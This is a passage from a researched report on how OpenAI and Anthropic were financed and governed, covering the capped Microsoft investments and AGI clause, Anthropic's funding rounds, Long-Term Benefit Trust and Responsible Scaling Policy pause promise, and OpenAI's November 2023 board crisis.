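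Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Microsoft (2019) described it as an exclusive computing partnership in which the two companies would build new supercomputing technology on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI (2019) added that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI had considered building a product but thought this would change its focus.

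OpenAI did not break down the $1 billion into cash and cloud credit. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described it as cash, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI* reports that Nadella told the New York Times much of it would return that way. Cash is more useful than credit because it can pay salaries, but for compute the two were almost equivalent because exclusivity required OpenAI to spend its computing budget at Microsoft.

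Microsoft and OpenAI kept the cap on Microsoft's return secret, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what it was. It became public in a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quoted in his Verge article *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The lawyers wrote that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to leave the 20-fold cap out of the announcement. They also described a second investment in March 2021, which neither company disclosed until January 2023.

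| Date | Investment | Cap, as reported later | Maximum return | What the companies published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion | The amount, Azure's exclusivity and the licensing of pre-AGI technology |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion | Nothing |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion | A further investment and continued exclusivity for Azure |

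Other evidence supports these numbers, although Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to choose unflattering facts. The maximum returns add up to $92 billion. Fortune (2023) found the same total in deal documents in January 2023, and a memo to Microsoft's board from that month also includes it. Nadella confirmed the figure in court in May 2026, according to GeekWire.

### Who would be paid first

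Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the order in which OpenAI would distribute its profits. According to documents Fortune saw, "first close partners", perhaps the 2019 investors, would first recover their investment. Microsoft would then receive 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Musk's lawyers described a division in which Microsoft took 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent until all outside investors had reached their caps.

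If the 49 percent share began once Microsoft had recovered its $13 billion, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion of profit to repay that sum and another $161 billion to bring Microsoft's total to $92 billion. By contrast, OpenAI expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022 on costs of about $544.5 million, which implies revenue of at most about $36 million.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated what the nonprofit stood to get. All the capped claims together came to $275 billion, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The nonprofit had a capped claim of its own, worth $6.08 billion, or 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued its contribution of intellectual property. Musk's lawyers put the outside investors' claims at $261 billion, so the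 accounts don't match exactly. With Schizer's figures, and before any later increase in the caps, the division would look like this:

| Total profit paid out | To investors | To the nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $269 billion | $6 billion | 2 percent |
| $500 billion | $269 billion | $231 billion | 46 percent |
| $1 trillion | $269 billion | $731 billion | 73 percent |
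| $5 trillion | $269 billion | $4.7 trillion | 95 percent |

### Whether the cap restrained anything

Critics immediately objected to the size of the cap. TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times could have worked about as well. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared a hundredfold return to that of an early investment in a very successful startup. Microsoft's cap was lower, but Hood noted in a July 2019 email to Nadella that it was still larger than 90 percent of public companies, and said she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, where no cap applied.

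OpenAI replied that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. The table supports this if the forecast is right, since the nonprofit receives only a small share of $275 billion in profit but almost three-quarters of $1 trillion. Whether an observer sees the cap as a large commitment to the nonprofit or an empty one therefore depends on whether they think such profits are possible.

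The 2023 agreement considerably weakened this reply. Press reports that year described a 20 percent annual rise in the cap, starting in 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the rise, but it appears in a footnote to the Microsoft board memo. At that rate, a $92 billion cap would double in a little under four years. In the first year, the rise would add $18.4 billion to what Microsoft could claim. With Microsoft receiving 49 percent of profits, OpenAI, which was still losing money in 2025, would need about $38 billion of profit that year just to keep the remaining claim from growing.

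If all the investors' claims rose by 20 percent a year and OpenAI paid nothing out for ten years, OpenAI would have to make about $1.7 trillion in profit before the nonprofit received the excess. The original cap would have worked whenever AGI arrived, but with the annual rise, the nonprofit would get most of the money only if huge profits came soon.

Even a strict cap would have had little influence on how investors behaved in these years, because until an investor reaches the limit, each extra dollar of payout is worth as much as it would be in an ordinary company. The cap determined who would get the money after a great success, but it gave nobody a reason to be more careful before then.

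### The AGI clause

Under the original AGI clause, Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. OpenAI published these terms on its website, and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the passage. The clause used OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, which depends on how much human work a system can do better than people.

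On paper, this was the board's strongest power over Microsoft, because the directors could cut off its access to the most valuable technology by determining that OpenAI had reached AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested at the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. This is probably a mistake, since Musk's own lawyers stated in their filing that the 2021 and 2023 licenses both excluded AGI.

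The clause was less clear about investors' profits. OpenAI had written in March 2019 that it hoped to create returns after building AGI, yet Fortune (2024) warned that investors might receive no return from AGI. The two companies also agreed on a measure of AGI based on profits, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. Under such a measure, the board could not cut Microsoft off until a very capable system was also very profitable. The software developer Simon Willison dates the end of the clause to April 2026.

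### One supplier and one dominant investor

Within six months of the 2019 deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In January 2023 OpenAI wrote that it trained all of its models on Azure systems, and that Azure would remain the exclusive provider for its research, products and service for outside developers. OpenAI got machines that no donor would have paid for, but it could no longer switch to another provider when Microsoft was short of capacity or charged too much.

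Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied software to IBM and then outgrown it in the personal computer business. To protect Microsoft, he secured rights to OpenAI's technology and permission to place staff there, up to 10 people under the 2021 agreement and 20 under the 2023 one.

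Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology grew quickly. In 2019 Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a license conflicted with the mission. According to Musk's lawyers, the first license covered a single model, but the 2021 agreement let Microsoft commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement's term, except AGI. If that is right, in less than two years OpenAI had given up much of the choice Brockman described.

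Microsoft also gained a veto over some of OpenAI's major decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, limited partners who had supplied most of the capital had to approve changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent, a share that later reached 98 percent. Brockman also told Kahn that Microsoft had an unused right to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

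This veto conflicted with OpenAI's announcement three months earlier, in March, that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors got nothing. After the deal, such a merger needed the consent of Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose. However, the approval rights in the memo do not cover decisions to train, delay or withhold a model, so the board could still stop a release on safety grounds. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval, but OpenAI may have avoided proposing anything it expected Microsoft to refuse.

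### How GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed the need for money

When OpenAI created the partnership, it planned to concentrate on research and leave products for later, but GPT-3 gave it something to sell. Microsoft took an exclusive license to the model in September 2020. During negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" so that it would be enthusiastic about investing again. In June 2021, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

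Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that target to justify a further investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and its business with corporate customers. This expansion is stronger evidence of investor influence than the cap or the veto, because OpenAI changed its work to secure the next round of funding. Murati wrote the notes at the time and confirmed them under oath, but they do not show that OpenAI gave up any particular safety measure to meet the target.

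OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI had previously needed money mainly to train models that it hoped would be valuable, but now it also needed computers to run ChatGPT for the people already trying to use it. Early in 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Altman had said in January that the only real reason to hurry with a paid version was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity". The $20-a-month subscription went on sale on February 1, about a week after Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

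The new users also gave investors evidence they could check for themselves, which the founders had lacked in 2017. But the users increased OpenAI's spending before they brought in much revenue. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Altman testified that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the public. He told the jury that OpenAI had by then raised about $175 billion, more than 13 times what Microsoft had committed by early 2023.

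## Anthropic's early fundraising, ownership structure and pause promise, 2021 to 2024

While OpenAI was starting to sell access to GPT-3, several people who had built the model left to found a rival, Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The team already believed in scaling, and when Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round in May 2021, it listed GPT-3, the scaling laws and "AI and Compute" among the team's earlier work.

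Contrary Research traces Anthropic's origins to safety worries described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper Dario Amodei co-wrote, and mentions OpenAI's capped-profit company and Microsoft's $1 billion as background. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he and his colleagues had not left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because it was selling products. He said they had a different vision of how to build AI, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with this account, since within three years it had also taken billions of dollars from cloud companies.

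### Why safety research seemed to need frontier money

Scaling laws describe how a model's average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but they don't predict particular abilities, including dangerous ones, which can appear suddenly. The founders' argument begins with this limitation. When Anthropic announced its second funding round, Amodei said the company would study both the predictable side of scaling and "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale".

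If some safety problems appear only in the largest models, researchers need such models to study them. Outsiders can query a rival's model but usually cannot inspect its parameters or retrain it, so a safety laboratory has to build its own, at a price that rises every year. Anthropic wrote that commercial success greatly helps to pay for this. Its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman went further in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

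The need for research access is a good reason to have a model near the frontier, but a weaker reason to sell that model or to be first, because a lab six months behind could study most of the same problems. Commercial success matters more for Anthropic's other aim, a "race to the top" in which competitors copy the safety practices of a successful company.

Critics object that another frontier laboratory speeds up the race, because it competes for chips and researchers and each model it releases gives the others a reason to hurry. They have pressed this objection harder as Anthropic has succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces a statement whose signatories complain that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the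 safety movement that helped create it.

Anthropic defends its work on frontier AI as a "calculated bet". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument depends on two claims that are hard to verify: that rivals would have moved about as fast without Anthropic, and that Anthropic acts differently from them when safety is expensive. The first claim was easier to believe in 2021, when Anthropic had no product, than it is now that Anthropic is a leader and can no longer say that others set the pace.

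### From wealthy individuals to cloud companies

Anthropic's first investors were mostly rich individuals, several of whom were already worried about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the 2021 round. Amodei said at the time that the company expected to focus on research at first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the 2022 round. Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large experiments.

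| Date | Main investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried, with FTX colleagues, Tallinn and others | $580 million |
| Late 2022 | Google | $300 million |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital, with Google, Salesforce Ventures and others | $450 million |
| September 2023 to March 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion |
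| November 2024 | Amazon | a further $4 billion |

Anthropic's early fundraising totals are uncertain. Fast Company Middle East reported that before the May 2023 round, one database listed a total of $1 billion and another listed $1.3 billion. The gap equals one $300 million investment, so one database may have treated two reports as the same investment while the other counted them separately.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate inherited the shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8 percent and reports that institutional buyers paid $884 million for it in 2024, though that price probably covers only the first and larger of two sales. Anthropic kept the cash it had raised. An 8 percent stake would be worth $77 billion at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, although later share issues would have shrunk the percentage.

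Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic became public in February 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*). According to Fortune (2023), Google bought an estimated 10 percent of the company, which implies a value of about $3 billion. Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. It paid $1.25 billion at first and the rest in March 2024.

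Google and Amazon also sold Anthropic computing power. Anthropic named Google Cloud its preferred provider in early 2023, then made Amazon Web Services its primary provider under the Amazon deal and agreed to train future models on Amazon's own chips. Much of the cash could therefore return to the investors as cloud spending, as it could with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, which had only Microsoft, Anthropic had two competing suppliers.

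Anthropic also gave its cloud investors less formal power than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Its charter provided for non-voting preferred shares, and its 2026 registration statement describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners. These shares have the same claim on the company's value as ordinary shares, but generally gain a vote only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

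Investors without votes can still have a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, and its stake was worth an estimated $135 billion to $160 billion. Although Amazon cannot vote on whether to release a model, it can decide whether to fund the next one and on what terms.

### The 2023 investor deck

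In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's third funding round. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and would require spending $1 billion over 18 months, according to the TechCrunch passage in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. VentureBeat contrasted these plans with the company's original focus on safety research, but noted that Amodei had already seen commercial possibilities in 2021.

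The fundraising target turned out to be too low. Amazon's $8 billion alone exceeded it within 20 months.

The spending forecast was also probably too low. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, so it would have reached $1 billion by October 2024 if it had spent about twice as fast in 2024. The company was growing much faster than that by every later measure.

Anthropic never released a model named Claude-Next. Within the 18 months it released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much better than Claude 2, but it did not publish how much compute it used to train them. Nobody can say whether Anthropic achieved the promised tenfold increase in capability, because capability has no agreed unit.

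Anthropic expected the model to need about 10²⁵ operations. TechCrunch described this as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models, in text reproduced by Future Timeline's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). The estimate was about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three weeks before the article, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Anthropic was asking investors for money to reach roughly the scale at which OpenAI already worked.

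This also helps explain the $1 billion. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would use up about $20 million worth of hardware and electricity, or perhaps $40 million at cloud prices. The rest must have been for access to a large cluster, failed experiments, staff and running the model for customers. Investors were paying for a company that could train such models repeatedly.

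The deck's boldest claim was that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. This was an effective sales argument because, if it was true, investors had to commit before they knew who was winning, and a lab that skipped a generation of models could not catch up.

So far the lead has changed hands too often to support the deck's claim. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years, then nearly all insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 thought Anthropic had pulled ahead, and after that the contest was too close to call. Google also recovered. Its Gemini models met a lukewarm reception at launch but were among the strongest for text, images and video in 2025, according to *Capital and Industry*. xAI did not exist when Anthropic wrote the deck, but by 2025 it had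 carried out the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI says lagging laboratories can catch up by developing better algorithms and data, copying the leaders' innovations, or training on text that the leaders' models produce. Only the first can put a laboratory in the lead, but the other two keep the gap small.

Anthropic's rise also counts against the claim. In May 2026 it passed OpenAI in both valuation and reported revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). But the prediction was about what would happen after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it could still come true. A weaker version of it already looks reasonable, since the companies that have caught up all had access to enormous amounts of money.

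Amodei made similar forecasts in public, with larger numbers. In an April 2024 interview, he said that training runs then under way cost close to $1 billion and that he expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. That summer he suggested that they might cost $10 billion or even $100 billion by 2027. The growth rate in his April forecast was close to the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI has since measured, which would turn $1 billion in 2024 into $3.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion in 2026.

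His starting point was probably too high, at least for Anthropic. In January 2025 he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic may have been spending far more on a larger, unreleased model. Its total spending grew as he predicted, but most of it paid for things other than final training runs.

### The original Long-Term Benefit Trust

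Anthropic's founders had seen a board of outsiders control a company that needed billions of dollars, and they designed a different structure for their own company. They began with a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) found that its first charter stated its purpose as developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may favor the public over profit, but they have little personal reason to do so because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

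Anthropic wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into its 2021 investment documents and completed the design in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which have almost no financial value but carry the power to elect and remove directors. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic control those shares. The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. Anthropic's board chose them, and the trustees then elected their successors to one-year terms.

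The trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Investors from the 2023 round onward would elect another. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors who might, for example, insist on evaluating a model for catastrophic risks instead of being first to market. The trustees do not run the company, and Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

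Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains the timetable. The trust would gain its majority on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough to move the date up to November 2024. In this case, faster fundraising gave the safety side more formal power about two and a half years early.

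The trustees were slow to use their power to elect directors. Anthropic had planned for them to elect their first in September 2023, but it did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and by that summer the trust had not replaced either of them. Anthropic has since announced that Bahl and Robinson have left too, leaving Shah as the only founding trustee still serving.

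Stockholders also kept a way to change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. The charter offered two routes, and both became harder a year after the trust gained its majority:

| Who has to agree | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three groups separately | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the 2021 investors' shares and of other voting preferred shares | 75 percent of the founders' shares, 50 percent of the 2021 investors' and 75 percent of the others |
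| Or all voting shares together | 75 percent | 85 percent |

Neither non-voting preferred shares nor the trust's own shares count toward these thresholds. The limits on Google's and Amazon's votes matter most here, because investors holding only non-voting preferred shares could not help remove the trust, however much they had invested.

The charter also requires 75 percent of the board, or four of five directors, to approve such a change. Once the trust has elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree, which is stronger protection than the word "failsafe" suggests. However, Anthropic had not published the separate trust agreement, which contains more of the rules, or a full list of who held the voting shares. Without that list, outsiders could not tell how many investors were needed to reach 85 percent, or whether the founders could block them.

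Some legal scholars still worry about stockholders' power to end the trust. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but does not resolve the conflict between mission and investors. After Anthropic's stock market listing, the trust is to keep its board majority, and the founders are to receive new voting rights.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

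On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), voluntary rules for when it could train and release stronger models. The rules cover catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

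| Level | What the model can do | Required to train or store it | Required to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2, including Claude 2 | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Protection from opportunistic thieves, and tests for ASL-3 abilities | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, and misuse reporting |
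| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows limited autonomy | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at great expense | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail, and software detects misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Anthropic must define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined |

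Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the next level. It later told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this promise was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its scaling policy. The rules allowed a laboratory to build a dangerous model only if it had the safeguards first. Anthropic argued that safety work would therefore become a way to unlock further scaling, and it hoped that competitors would adopt the same rules.

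To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic would test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the level of real concern. If the danger began at 600 units of effective compute, the threshold would be 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and the next test would come at 396. The model would fail that test, but training could stop before it reached 600.

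After a failed test, Anthropic could continue only if the next level's safeguards were already in place. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If it decided the test had been too sensitive, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down access to the parameters and consider deleting them.

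Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the trust, without the trustees' consent. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling AI toward catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening the rules in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated its abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin on which the promise to stop in time depended, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal for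 the time being because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

### What a pause would have cost

Anthropic never had to pause under the first version of the policy, because it classed the models it released as ASL-2. In the policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", but it did not specify a cash reserve or a length of time. Customers and distribution partners would have kept their existing models during a pause, so Anthropic would have kept its current sales but lost growth.

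Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is growth of about 25 percent a month. If a pause had held run-rate revenue at $87 million for six months and growth had then resumed at the same rate, Anthropic would have ended the year at about $260 million and lost roughly $230 million in revenue. The loss would have been smaller if the existing models had kept attracting customers during the pause, and larger if rivals had taken customers permanently.

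Anthropic would also have had to keep paying staff and suppliers during a pause. At twice its 2023 rate of spending, six months would have cost about $430 million. Amazon had finished investing its first $4 billion by March 2024, and most of Anthropic's funding was equity or notes meant to convert into equity, so few investors could have demanded their money back. The company could therefore have afforded a pause of six months or longer in 2024.

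If the forecast in the investor deck was right and the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch, stopping for six months in 2024 might have lost Anthropic its place among them, and with it most of the value that investors had paid for. Anthropic gave investors this forecast and made its pause promise to the public within five months of each other. The two are compatible only if Anthropic expected a pause to be short, expected rivals to pause too, or was willing to fall behind.

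Amazon announced its investment six days after the RSP appeared, so the pause promise evidently did not deter it. Amazon may have accepted the risk or thought a pause unlikely. Anthropic warned that the ASL-3 requirements could become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It kept the pause commitment in later versions of the policy until it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

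## OpenAI's board crisis and its promise of compute for safety research, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's safety arrangements came under pressure in 2023 and 2024, while Anthropic never had to act on its pause promise in those years. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. In November, the nonprofit's directors fired Altman as chief executive, but within five days he was back and most of them had agreed to leave. By May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team it set up to do the research.

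### Why the board fired Altman

The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company, so a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the company's chief executive without a vote by investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its veto did not cover the choice of chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

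On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used this power to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. The four were McCauley, Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati, by then chief technology officer, became interim chief executive with less than a day's notice. GeekWire reported that she called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

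Much of the case against Altman came from Sutskever. He says in the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She later testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

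The other directors also had complaints. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Click2Houston (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of problems with honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

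One allegation did concern safety. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same dispute, but he conceded in his deposition that he knew about it only secondhand and did not know whether the review had taken place.

None of these complaints was about money. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as causes. It found that the directors had been entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct had not required it. An obvious weakness of the review is that Altman had proposed the two directors who oversaw it, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers,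 though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

### Five days in November

By Friday night Brockman and OpenAI's head of research had resigned. Kevin Scott of Microsoft wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would leave too. Many of them also had money at stake, because the firing put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

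On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his colleagues, with papers ready to file on Monday morning. That weekend OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify. Microsoft's veto over mergers would also have been an obstacle.

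On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his team. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who now regretted his vote. Investors still hoped Altman would return if the board resigned, according to a headline that day in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced his return, with a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

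### Money, loyalty and a poor explanation

Microsoft's public offer made employees' threat to resign much more serious, but it cannot have started the revolt, because they were already making that threat two days earlier. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and gave Altman far more leverage.

Few other employers could have made such an offer, since Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers, held licenses to its technology, and was willing to compensate employees for the shares they would lose. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, while *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Either figure is about twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Nadella denied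 demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to stop the staff from joining or starting a competitor.

How much the employees' own shares mattered is harder to judge, because employees who wanted to protect their stake and those who were loyal to Altman would have signed the same letter. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He said he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as CTech quotes him. OpenAI's executives had made the same argument to the board, adding that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said Toner replied that destroying it would be consistent with the mission.

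The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, said he could not get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, their appointee, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati could have told the staff how much of the evidence had come from her, but she didn't. In her deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

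With a clear public case, the board might have kept more of OpenAI's staff. The company would still have depended on Microsoft for its computers, and its leaders thought they needed that kind of backing. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers played depositions from McCauley and Murati at the trial to show that the company's leaders had considered massive outside investment necessary.

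Microsoft also influenced who replaced the directors. In a text thread with Altman and Nadella about the candidates, Scott gave one a "strong strong no". GeekWire later reported that an unredacted version showed this was Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Summers joined the board anyway. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Nadella said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in that field.

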